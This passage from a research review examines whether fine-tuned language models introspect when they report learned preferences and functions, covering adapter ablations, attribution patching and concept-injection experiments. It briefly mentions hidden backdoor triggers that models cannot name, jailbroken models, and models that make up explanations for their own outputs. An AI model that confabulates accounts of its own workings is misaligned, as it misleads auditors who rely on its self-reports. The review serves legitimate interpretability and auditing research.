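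One question was harder to answer by naming a concept, since it asked for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). Making the word "risk" more likely doesn't directly produce a high number, so the effect must go beyond a preference for a few words. It could still be a general tilt towards risk that also affects numbers.

Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model only about itself. Questions about other people would help to show how broadly the risk vector affects its answers. A researcher could add the vector and ask whether a cautious accountant prefers risk or safety, or how most people choose between lotteries. If the model describes everyone as loving risk, the vector is affecting all its answers, whereas if it describes only itself that way, the effect is more specific. A trained habit can spread to descriptions of other people. Agarwal's recipe model,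 for example, seemed to avoid the word "butter" no matter whose cooking it described.

The same doubt applies to the invented words. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms, they included the phrase from training, "Give me a {new word} answer", to make sure that the word had its usual effect. The word was therefore influencing the model's description of it. If the word causes wrong answers, it could make that description wrong too.

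If the concept does influence every answer, the report "I am risk-seeking" would still be true, and it would be grounded in the sense used here, because one cause produces both the choices and the statement. But an auditor should be wary of it, because the same model might attribute the same trait to anyone. Definitions of codenamed functions are less open to this objection, because the vector is present only at the codename and a vague tendency to mention arithmetic would not produce "3x + 2". In that case the model reports a fact about a named function, which requires no self-knowledge.

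### Three ways to compute x + 14

Even if a model's report of "x + 14" is accurate, and the report and the outputs depend on the same vector, this doesn't establish how the model gets from 19 to 33. It could do so in at least three ways. The codename might supply the number 14 to the same mechanism that the model uses for ordinary sums. The network might have stored each training pair, so that f and 19 together retrieve 33. Or it might interpolate, estimating the output from those it learned for nearby inputs, as some models do with examples in a prompt.

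The table sets out a proposed test that none of the studies described so far has run. The original experiment covered the whole range from −99 to 98, so the test requires leaving some inputs out of training. A researcher could omit a few isolated numbers, such as 19, and a block, such as 40 to 60.

| Evidence | Reused addition | Stored pairs | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs left out of training | About as accurate as on written sums such as 19 + 14 | Wrong, even for isolated numbers | Nearly right for isolated numbers, worse inside the block and beyond 98 |
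| Probes | A probe trained to read 14 in written sums also reads it at the codename | No constant at the codename, and the output appears only once the codename and input have combined | The rough size of the output is easier to read than its last digit |
| Ablations | Removing the components that add numbers breaks written sums and f together | The same removal breaks written sums but leaves f intact on trained inputs | The same removal leaves f roughly right |

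A function such as x mod 3, whose outputs run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, would be a better choice for the first row than x + 14. A network that continues a straight line from its nearest examples will get every value of x + 14 right, including f(150), and will look as though it is adding. With x mod 3, it would be easier to tell whether the network computes the function or estimates from nearby examples, because the outputs for 18 and 20 are a poor guide to the output for 19. The predictions about probes and ablations would then concern the mechanism that computes remainders.

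Studies of ordinary addition suggest what to look for in the other two rows. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an older open model, represents numbers along a helix, a shape that combines steady growth with repeating cycles. Removing the dimensions that hold the helix hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the entire layer. If a model reuses this kind of mechanism to compute f, the same removal should also ruin its ability to compute f.

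In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a task even closer to f. They gave Llama 3 8B five examples of an unstated "add k" rule, with k between 1 and 30, and asked it to apply the rule to a new number. Three of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer, carried most of the information about k. When the researchers added the outputs of these three heads to a prompt with no examples, along with a signal from 30 other heads that was the same for every k, the model reached 79% accuracy, compared with 87% when it saw the examples. Removing the information about k from the three heads in prompts with examples cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to random sets of three other important heads usually had almost no effect.

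Each head represented k in six dimensions. Four followed cycles of length 2, 5 and 10, which together give the last digit, and two followed cycles of 25 and 50, which give the approximate size. In this code, 14 and 24 would look the same in the first four dimensions and differ in the other two. This can be tested on f. If a fine-tuned model uses the same mechanism, the codename should produce the pattern for 14 in these dimensions, and replacing it with the pattern for 24 should change f(19) from 33 to 43. But Llama worked out k from examples in the prompt, and a model that learned its function in training may store the constant differently.

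Wang and colleagues' trained vector is already evidence that the models using it did not store input-output pairs. The vector was the same for every input, and the frozen network had no table of values for a function it had never seen, so it almost certainly had to use computations it could already perform. An adapter on every layer has far more room to store pairs. This might explain why models with those adapters failed to produce definitions, because a model that has memorised outputs may have no constant to state. Running the proposed test on both kinds of model would show whether this guess is right.

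### How a network can assemble "+1"

Even when a model reuses its mechanism for addition, the learned part of the function may not be in any one part of the model. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 and asked for 3 + 3, for which the answer that fits the pattern is 7. All six models could follow the pattern to some extent, and the newer ones were almost perfect after eight examples.

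Patching activations in Gemma 2 9B between prompts with true sums and prompts with false ones suggests a computation with four steps. First, the early layers compute the ordinary sum, so at "1 + 1 =" the model predicts 2. When the next token is 3, one group of attention heads encodes the discrepancy. At the final "3 + 3 =", a second group retrieves that information from the examples and raises the answer by 1. Heads in the last two layers then appear to determine whether the model outputs 6 or 7.

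The second group contained six heads. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the pattern on 86% of the false sums. When the researchers replaced the output of these six heads with the output the same heads produced on true sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

No head in the group computes "+1" on its own. The researchers added each head's output to a prompt where the model would normally repeat a digit x, and recorded which digits became more or less likely. They included three more heads with weaker effects.

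| Head (layer and number) | Effect when the digit is x |
|---|---|
| 39.7 | Makes x + 1 more likely |
| 32.1 | Makes all digits above x more likely |
| 28.6 | Makes x − 1 less likely |
| 24.9 | Makes x less likely |
| All nine heads together | Makes x + 1 the favoured answer |

In this model, "add 1" accurately describes what the nine heads do together, but not what most of them do individually, so a probe or ablation aimed at one head could easily miss the function. Patching out head 39.7's direct effect moved the model only about a quarter of the way back to the ordinary answer. In Llama, by contrast, Hu and colleagues found that any one of the three heads could carry most of the information about k if they amplified its output enough.

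The heads also contribute to other tasks that involve a shift, such as replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Another is addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 is 43 because digits carry at 8 instead of 10. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma examples of this task, and the model seemed to add in base 10, which gives 41, and then sometimes add a correction. When the base-10 answer was right, the model left it unchanged in 93 of 100 cases. In two kinds of problem that needed a correction, it made the right one in only 16 and 14 of 100. The statement "I am adding in base 8" would fit many of the model's answers but misdescribe how it got them.

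The study provides only limited evidence about f, because the model learned "+1" from the prompt, the tasks all involve shifts, and, as the researchers acknowledge, their circuit doesn't account for the whole computation. Still, the study shows that a short formula can correctly describe a mechanism with many parts, provided it describes their combined effect.

A model's own account of its method is a poor guide to choosing between such possibilities. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added by parallel paths. Anthropic estimates that tracing such paths takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Testing f on inputs outside its training range takes seconds, and a wrong answer for f(150) would cast doubt on the idea that the model reuses addition to compute f, without anyone having to examine the network's internals.

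## Testing whether the report and the behaviour have a common internal cause

An ordinary adapter, unlike a single vector at a codename, adds weights in every layer, so a model could store what it learned twice, once for its behaviour and once for its reports. Morris and Plunkett point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might be two separate effects of the same training. Showing that a report is grounded requires evidence that the report and the behaviour have a common cause inside the model.

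Atkinson and colleagues developed a test for whether a model's report and its behaviour have a common internal cause. They train a model only on choices, find one version that reports its weights accurately and one that doesn't, and compare which parts of each adapter matter for choosing and which matter for reporting.

### Making an accurate and an inaccurate reporter

As in the original experiment on GPT-4o, there are 100 characters, each with five random weights and one type of product. Gregor Samsa chooses washing machines, for example, and Prometheus chooses hotels. The researchers rescale each character's weights so that the largest absolute value is 100. For example, a draw of (40, −80, 20, 8, −60) becomes (50, −100, 25, 10, −75).

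| Part of the procedure | Setting |
|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter | LoRA of width 8 on all seven large weight matrices in every layer |
| Training | One pass through the choices, 32 at a time, with a learning rate of 0.0001 |
| Recovering weights from behaviour | Logistic regression on 16 choices per character |
| Collecting reports | 24 requests per character, with the valid answers averaged |

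The wording of the report requests also follows the GPT-4o experiment, and reports and choices again come from separate conversations.

The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings for the main 32B model and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and report accuracy after 2,000 steps. They therefore selected the model partly for its reports, although they never trained it on reports. Repeating the experiment with a single arbitrary setting may not produce accurate reports.

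This is the run in which the model chose well before it reported accurately. At step 1,000, decision performance was 0.82 and report accuracy was about 0.25. At step 3,000, they were 0.92 and 0.83. These two checkpoints (saved copies of the model) are useful to compare because both choose well but only the later one reports accurately.

Models of all five sizes reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Training on random weights removed any accuracy their reports had owed to common sense, and only the 32B model's reports began to regain accuracy.

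The 4B and 8B models ended with negative report accuracy, which nobody has explained. Since the hidden weights are random, reports unrelated to them should score about zero on average. With 32 characters tested, chance would typically move that average by about 0.09 in either direction. A clearly negative score suggests that training changed the reports in the wrong direction, so that a model that avoids noisy hotels tends to report that it likes noise.

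The researchers repeated the training on two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, and report accuracy either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. Of 15 runs, the only ones that combined decision performance of at least 0.9 with report accuracy of at least 0.8 used the 31B model. In every other run with good decision performance, report accuracy was 0.3 or below. The long delay may therefore be peculiar to Qwen3 or to the run where it appeared.

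The other check let the Qwen3 model write out its reasoning before answering, though its training had never included reasoning. Its report accuracy stayed fairly high throughout training instead of collapsing early. So the model's poor reports at step 1,000 depended on having to answer immediately. This was a single run, and the researchers don't explain the result.

### Where the adapter stores the preferences

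To locate the preferences, the researchers removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on through all 64, leaving the original model in place. They then repeated this starting from the last layer. At each stage they measured how well the choices and the reports matched the target weights, and noted the layer at which each score was halfway between its starting and final values. These halfway points came 5 to 6 layers earlier in the step-3,000 model than in the step-1,000 model.

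Where the preferences are stored matters because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Suppose the circuits that turn a preference into a stated number are in the middle of the network, and the adapter adds Prometheus's preferences after them. The preferences would then arrive too late to affect the report but early enough to affect the choice between "A" and "B". This would also explain the result with reasoning, because each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer, where the whole network can use it.

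The ablations alone only weakly support this account, because the step-3,000 model had also trained for three times as long, and its preferences might have moved earlier for reasons unrelated to reporting. The Gemma 4 run with accurate reports showed the same early storage, which supports the account slightly. A freezing experiment is better evidence because it directly controls where the preferences are stored.

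The researchers used the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report accurately when they trained adapters on all its layers. They then trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With adapters on the first 10 or more layers, the model still learned to choose well, scoring at least 0.75. With adapters on the first 10, 15 or 20, it also reported markedly more accurately than the models with adapters on later layers too.

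A model with a smaller adapter might report more accurately simply because the adapter has fewer weights to overfit. To test this, the researchers reversed the experiment, freezing the early layers and training the late ones. Report accuracy was about zero when they froze the first 20 or more layers and negative when they froze the first 5, 10 or 15. The location of the trained weights therefore matters, not just their number.

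The 14B model could report its preferences once training had to store them in early layers, so its earlier failure was not simply a lack of ability. Wang and colleagues' results with one-layer adapters fit this pattern, since layer 2 was the best place to teach Gemma 3 a function it could state. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the full 14B model stores preferences in two forms, an early one that supports accurate reports and a late one that produces inaccurate ones. They also speculate that the 4B and 8B models have only the late form, which would explain why these models report badly, but not why their errors run in the opposite direction from the truth.

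Research on simple facts independently supports the idea that where a model stores something it has learned determines what the model can do with it. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained the open model OLMo-7b on invented facts while freezing some of its layers. For facts like "John Doe lives in Tokyo", they tested whether the model could name the language people speak in John Doe's city. For facts like "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", they asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The score was the correct answer's rank among the alternatives, with 0 being perfect.

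| Layers frozen during training | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All, so no training | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Every trained version of the model recalled the facts perfectly. But to name the language, the model had to retrieve "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to look up what people speak there, so freezing the early layers harmed those answers most. Freezing the same layers improved the answers about the mayor, just as freezing late layers improved the 14B model's reports. These tasks involve facts, not preferences, so the support is indirect.

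A model that stores its preferences late might retrieve them only when it is about to answer. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes retrieved newly learned facts about films while reading an actor's name and sometimes at the last token before the answer. Either route alone could be enough. Retrieval at the last token could let a model choose well without making its preferences available to the circuits that produce its reports, although nobody has shown that the step-1,000 model works this way.

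### Scoring the parts of an adapter

If a model that reports accurately uses the same stored preferences for its reports and its behaviour, the same parts of its adapter should matter for both. Activation patching can measure each part's importance directly, but it needs a separate run for each part, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components.

Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying the slope by the size of the change gives the estimated effect. For a part with activation a, an output M and a change of δ, the two quantities are:

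true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = (slope of M at a) × δ

This works well only if the slope stays roughly constant. Suppose M is the square of a, and a changes from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is only 2 × 2 = 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error in real models to how the rest of the network responds to the change, so the error can't be detected by inspecting only the part being patched. A similar problem occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching can miss important components because the slope there is nearly zero.

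A common remedy, called integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct 8. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that the sets of components identified this way often reproduced a model's behaviour better than those identified with a single slope.

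Atkinson and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole adapter:

1. Take 50 prompts for one task, either choosing or reporting.
2. Scale all the adapter's outputs together from off to on, stopping at seven evenly spaced points.
3. At each point, measure how far the model's predictions are from those with the adapter fully on. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For choices, it covers only the prediction of "A" or "B". For reports, it covers only the digits and signs of the stated weights, and where each number ends.
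4. Multiply each adapter output by the slope of that distance, and average over the seven points. This gives a score for every output dimension of every adapted matrix.
5. Repeat for the other task, and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores.

The result, called attribution similarity, is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for choosing and reporting, and 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

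### The 32 matched pairs

The two checkpoints contain much that is unrelated to any one character, such as the ability to recognise the task. To isolate a character's preferences, the researchers froze each checkpoint as a backbone and trained a very small adapter, of width 2, on top of it for 24 steps on the choices of one new character. The character, data, settings and starting values were the same for both backbones.

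To be kept, a pair of adapters had to pass three filters. The adapter on the early backbone needed a report accuracy below 0.3, and the one on the late backbone needed one above 0.9. Both adapters needed a decision performance of at least 0.9, and at least 90% of each adapter's reports had to be in the right format. This left 32 pairs.

| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
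| Backbone | Step 3,000 | Step 1,000 |
| Mean attribution similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation of the similarity | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Layer that matters most for choosing | 38 | 49 |
| Layer that matters most for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The difference between the means is 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36. Ten pairs chosen at random without filtering gave a difference of 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33), so the filters didn't create the difference.

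Reports depend most on layer 38 in both accurate and inaccurate reporters, but the inaccurate reporters' choices depend most on layer 49. This fits the storage account well. It looks as though the network produces reports in much the same place in both groups, and the reports become accurate when the preferences behind the choices are there too.

The result depends on averaging the slopes over several points. With one point instead of seven, the difference was 0.06 and its interval included zero. It was 0.10 with three points, jumped to 0.31 with four, and declined slowly to 0.26 with seven. The researchers consider the estimate stable from four points onward. Anyone repeating the test should try more than seven, because the abrupt jump suggests that the slopes change sharply between some of the points.

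### Testing one task with the other's components

Overlap between the components a model uses for two tasks doesn't guarantee that the tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found the components that GPT-2 small uses for several tasks, then tested each set on the other tasks. The components for naming a word's category and those for naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category components did 61% as well as the country components on the country task, but the country components did only 20% as well as the category components on the category task. Another pair of tasks had a similar overlap of 0.64, but each task's components worked well on the other task.

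Atkinson and colleagues therefore followed up with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and ran the other task. The backbone stayed fully active, so switching off part of the small adapter didn't break the model. They calculated how much of the full adapter's effect came back:

recovered share = 1 − (distance from the full adapter with k matrices on) / (distance from the full adapter with none on)

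If the backbone's predictions are 2.0 away from the full adapter's, and switching on ten matrices reduces the distance to 0.5, those ten have recovered 75% of the adapter's effect. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices to recover the same share as those that reported inaccurately.

This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because it shows that matrices chosen for their importance to one task produce the model's behaviour on the other. However, randomly chosen matrices also recovered more of the effect in the accurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues see this as a sign of greater sharing between tasks. Alternatively, these adapters may spread their effect over more matrices, so that any handful recovers part of it. Ranking and testing the matrices on the same task would be a useful control. If the accurate reporters needed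 far fewer matrices there too, some of their advantage would not be due to sharing.

### Two groups on two backbones

Attribution similarity differs on average between accurate and inaccurate reporters, but it does not reliably classify a single model. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.2 would misclassify about 30% of the accurate reporters and 12% of the inaccurate ones. These errors matter because an auditor usually has one model to judge and no matched partner to compare it with.

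A more serious problem is that every accurate reporter in the main comparison uses the step-3,000 backbone and every inaccurate one uses the step-1,000 backbone. Anything else that changed over those 2,000 steps could explain the higher similarity. The 64 subjects are also not independent, because they share two backbones from a single training run, so the interval of 0.16 to 0.36 reflects differences among characters but not among training runs.

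One test avoids this problem. The researchers ran it on the step-1,000 model alone, without small adapters, because that model's report accuracy varied a good deal among the 100 characters, even though the average was low. Reports were more accurate for characters with higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 (0.006 to 0.375). The researchers call this "a sign of life", and it means similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

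The next step is to repeat the full comparison on several backbones, each given the same amount of training. The Gemma 4 runs would suit this because some ended with accurate reports and others with inaccurate ones. So far, the researchers have used those runs only for the layer ablations.

The setting is also very simple, since the functions are linear with five weights and the filter on decision performance ensures that the choices nearly follow them. The learned preferences are confined to an adapter that researchers can switch off, unlike what a model learned in its original training. The method does not require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle work on a report in an unfamiliar language or a hidden code. But the researchers had to know which tokens expressed the weights, and deciding which words to score would be harder in a paragraph of free text.

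### Accurate reporters with low similarity

Some accurate reporters had low attribution similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be correct confabulators, meaning that their reports are accurate but not grounded in the computation behind their behaviour. If so, noise does not fully explain the overlap between the groups, because the test would be measuring whether reports are grounded.

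Neither backbone had seen the new characters, and the characters' weights were random, so reports with an accuracy above 0.9 must draw on the small adapter, which was trained only on choices. A correct confabulator would therefore have to hold the character's preferences twice, with one copy affecting the choices and the other affecting the reports, even though nothing in training rewarded the second copy. This could happen as a side effect, but I think a measurement problem is more likely in at least some of these cases. The scores are estimates, and two tasks might use the same preferences through partly different matrices.

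An intervention on the individual adapter could settle whether the report and the choices have a common cause. A researcher would switch off the matrices that matter most for the model's choices until the choices no longer followed the character's weights, then ask the model for those weights again. The report should also fail if it is grounded in the computation behind the choices, but it would remain correct if the model is confabulating.

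High similarity is evidence that the report and the behaviour have a common cause. The researchers describe it as sufficient evidence that reports are accurate, but a report can share a cause with the behaviour and still be inaccurate, so someone still has to compare the two.

### Introspection or shared storage

If better experiments confirmed the common cause, they would show that the model uses one store of information about Prometheus, such as his dislike of noisy hotels, both to choose for him and to describe his tastes. That would be enough for a grounded report in the sense used here.

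Even if a report and a behaviour have a common internal cause, it isn't clear that the report involves any knowledge of the model's own decision-making. Feng and colleagues' model used one stored fact about John Doe to answer different questions, but we wouldn't normally call it introspection when the model named the language of his city. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar objection to the original experiment on GPT-4o in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Training may have updated what the model knows about its preferences, so that it reports them accurately by retrieving a stored fact, without monitoring how it makes decisions.

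The request asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute while deciding, even though the model hasn't stated a decision in that conversation. The model may silently work out which hotel Prometheus would prefer and report on that, or it may just look up his preferences. Attribution patching can't easily distinguish these two processes, because both would use the same stored weights.

A researcher could distinguish them by making one decision depart from the stored preferences. The researcher would block the effect of noise while the model chooses between two hotels, then remove the block and ask, in the same conversation, how much weight the model gave to noise. The hotels should be a pair for which the model makes the same choice with or without the block, so that it can't infer the change from its own answer. A model that looks up Prometheus's preferences would report the usual weight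 for noise, while one with information about the decision it had just made should report a weight near zero.

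## Introspective access or learned self-description

Suppose a model trained only on Prometheus's hotel choices reports that it gives street noise a weight of −80, and its choices are consistent with that weight. The report may draw on the same state that makes the model reject noisy hotels, which would be introspective access. Or training on the choices may also have installed a separate fact, that noise counts heavily against a hotel for Prometheus, which the model uses to answer questions about the weight but not to choose hotels. In that case, the report would be a learned self-description.

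Plunkett and colleagues called their requests "introspection prompts", but they take no position on whether the models introspected or whether fine-tuning instilled, as a side effect, "a disposition to accurately report those weights".

The shared-cause measurements on Qwen3 make it less likely that the model's self-description is a fact wholly separate from the behavior it describes, at least for characters with high attribution similarity, but they don't show whether the model monitors its decisions. Researchers disagree about how much more a report needs to count as introspection, and reports of learned functions qualify under some of their criteria but not others.

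### Criteria for introspection, applied to learned functions

Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and grounded, and adds two further conditions. Internality means that the state must influence the report inside the network, without passing through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own strange answers that someone has jailbroken it fails this condition, because any reader of the transcript could infer the same. Metacognitive representation means that the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. In Lindsey's example, a researcher stimulates neurons that push a model to write "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the ordinary words "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it write "love". The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not register the state as its own before writing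 the word.

The reports of learned weights are moderately accurate, and they satisfy internality because the models made their choices and their reports in separate conversations. The evidence on grounding comes from Qwen3, not GPT-4o. Nobody has tested whether a model forms a metacognitive representation of a learned function. Answering "f adds 14" doesn't require such a representation, because the answer describes a named function rather than the model. The answer "I am risk-seeking" may have the same flaw as the answer "love" if the trained vector only makes risk more prominent in whatever the model writes.

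*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. The paper responds to a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, which requires only an accurate report causally linked to the state. Under the looser definition, a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on him and says he has a fever would be introspecting.

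In Comşa and Shanahan's example, a model used a sentence it had just written to judge its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence.

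Applied to learned weights, this standard is hard to meet. Suppose an outsider watches n choices and adds up, attribute by attribute, how far the chosen option exceeded the rejected one. If the differences are roughly normal and the choices follow five weights exactly, the correlation between these totals and the true weights is about

√(0.64 / (0.64 + 4.36/n))

where 0.64 is 2/π and 4.36 is 5 − 2/π. That gives .55 for three choices and .77 for ten. GPT-4o's reports scored .54 after Plunkett and colleagues had averaged ten of them per agent. A real model's choices are noisier than this calculation assumes, so an outsider would need somewhat more than three, but a choice takes a one-letter answer and a report takes five numbers. The outsider probably wins. Singh and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic: access to the weights is privileged compared with an observer confined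 to one conversation, but not compared with one who may sample the model's choices. "x + 14" does no better, since anyone who assumes a straight line can recover it from two outputs.

Failing this test does not show that the model recalled a learned description. A model could draw on its actual weights but report them inaccurately, and so do worse than a regression that takes little compute. Song and colleagues' standard measures whether asking the model is worthwhile, not how the model produces its answer. Asking would be worthwhile for a hidden trigger, because an outsider might have to try an enormous number of prompts to find the trigger word. But after ordinary training, models could not name their triggers.

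Causal bypassing, a problem Morris and Plunkett raise in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, concerns the experiments more than the definition. To show that a report depends on a state, a researcher changes the state and checks whether the report changes. If the intervention can also alter the report in another way, a matching change is weak evidence that the report depends on the state. Fine-tuning is poorly suited to this test because it can alter anything in the network. Morris and Plunkett recommend an intervention that changes the state but has no other plausible way of producing an accurate report about it. For learned functions, training a single vector at a codename comes closest because the rest of the network stays frozen.

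Singh and colleagues add two requirements that accuracy alone can't satisfy. One is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large would be accurate and causally sensitive, but it wouldn't need to represent the activations as activations.

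They call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. They think it addresses privileged access well but leaves second-order computation open, because the models may be retrieving a stored fact. The weights are also stable traits, so a model could report them without revealing anything about how it computed a particular choice.

### Models that predict their own answers

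The best-known early evidence for access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested models' predictions of their own behaviour, not their descriptions of learned functions. The researchers fine-tuned a model to answer questions about what it would say, such as the second character of its answer to a given prompt. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's answers, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although they had not retrained it to predict its own answers.

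The standard reply is that the model may be simulating itself. When asked for the second character of its answer, for example, it may work out the answer internally and then read off that character. Binder and colleagues propose this mechanism themselves, and their negative results fit it. The models failed to predict properties of long answers, which a network probably can't work out in full before it starts writing. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them, and the training did not clearly improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

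Self-simulation gives a model information that an outsider lacks, but it would not by itself produce the reports discussed here. Simulating one of Prometheus's choices yields "A" or "B", not five weights, and simulating f(19) yields 33, not a formula. To report the weights or the formula, the model would have to simulate many cases and fit a rule to them before writing its first word. So for learned functions, the self-prediction results do little to support introspective access, and the self-simulation reply does little to undermine it.

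There is another problem with comparing Llama and GPT-4o, which is that they are very different models. A person might predict a twin much better than a stranger without having any access to the twin's mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. The direct measure took a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, S₁ and S₂, and computed

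log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

from the probabilities the model assigned to them. The other measure asked the model which was the better English sentence, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers.

If models can introspect, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. One study found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. The models did well on grammar whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, so they understood the questions, but the two measures agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's answers about grammar seem to draw on knowledge that partly differs from what it uses to write.

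This result is limited evidence against Binder and colleagues, because they found strong self-prediction only after training models to do it, and nobody had trained the 21 models to report on themselves. Still, no self-prediction result can establish introspective access until someone has tested how well the most similar available model makes the same predictions. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested about ten recent models without fine-tuning on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own answer. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the other models came mostly from different families, so similarity could explain the advantage here too.

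### Injecting a concept and asking what happened

Lindsey's experiments come closer to ruling out a learned description, because they create a state that no training example described. He built a vector for a concept by recording Claude's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word for that concept, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked what it noticed. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected something before it mentioned the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

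| Test on Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept vectors at the best layer and strength | About 20% of trials successful |
| No injection | No false reports in 100 trials |
| Random vectors, injected more strongly | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection |
| Unrelated questions whose usual answer is "no" | Injection did not produce more "yes" answers |

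The last row matters because injection might just make the model more likely to agree. Even so, the model usually failed. Lindsey also suspects that the model invents much of the detail it adds in successful trials, such as the claim that a thought feels "overly intense".

Morris and Plunkett at first thought this injection experiment was the only one that clearly avoids causal bypassing. A vector for "ocean" is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could make a model report an injection unless the model registered the changed state. But a reader of their post pointed out that the vector could make the model more likely to mention oceans, and that claiming an injection creates an opening to do so. Similarly, suppose a playwright has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene where a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient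 notices anything. He will have the patient say "yes" because the patient can then mention an aardvark.

Lindsey tested this with a variant that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention oceans either way, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. Morris and Plunkett think the variant partly answers the objection. They suggest a harder one, in which the researcher says the injected thoughts will concern one topic and then injects another, so that a bias towards mentioning the injected topic would favour answering "no".

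Another of Lindsey's experiments shows a model using its earlier internal states without being told about injections. He forced Claude to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it said with earlier activations that represent what it was about to say. But it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, so a single answer can contain both a claim grounded in internal states and an invented explanation.

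Even reliable detection would not be enough for a learned function, because an auditor wants to know what the model learned. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can tell that something happened but can't reliably say what, and that they often guess common words instead. A comparable report about Prometheus would be "my preferences have changed", with no mention of the −80.

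### Are models reading their states or their inputs?

Singh and colleagues tested two kinds of evidence for access and found simpler explanations for both.

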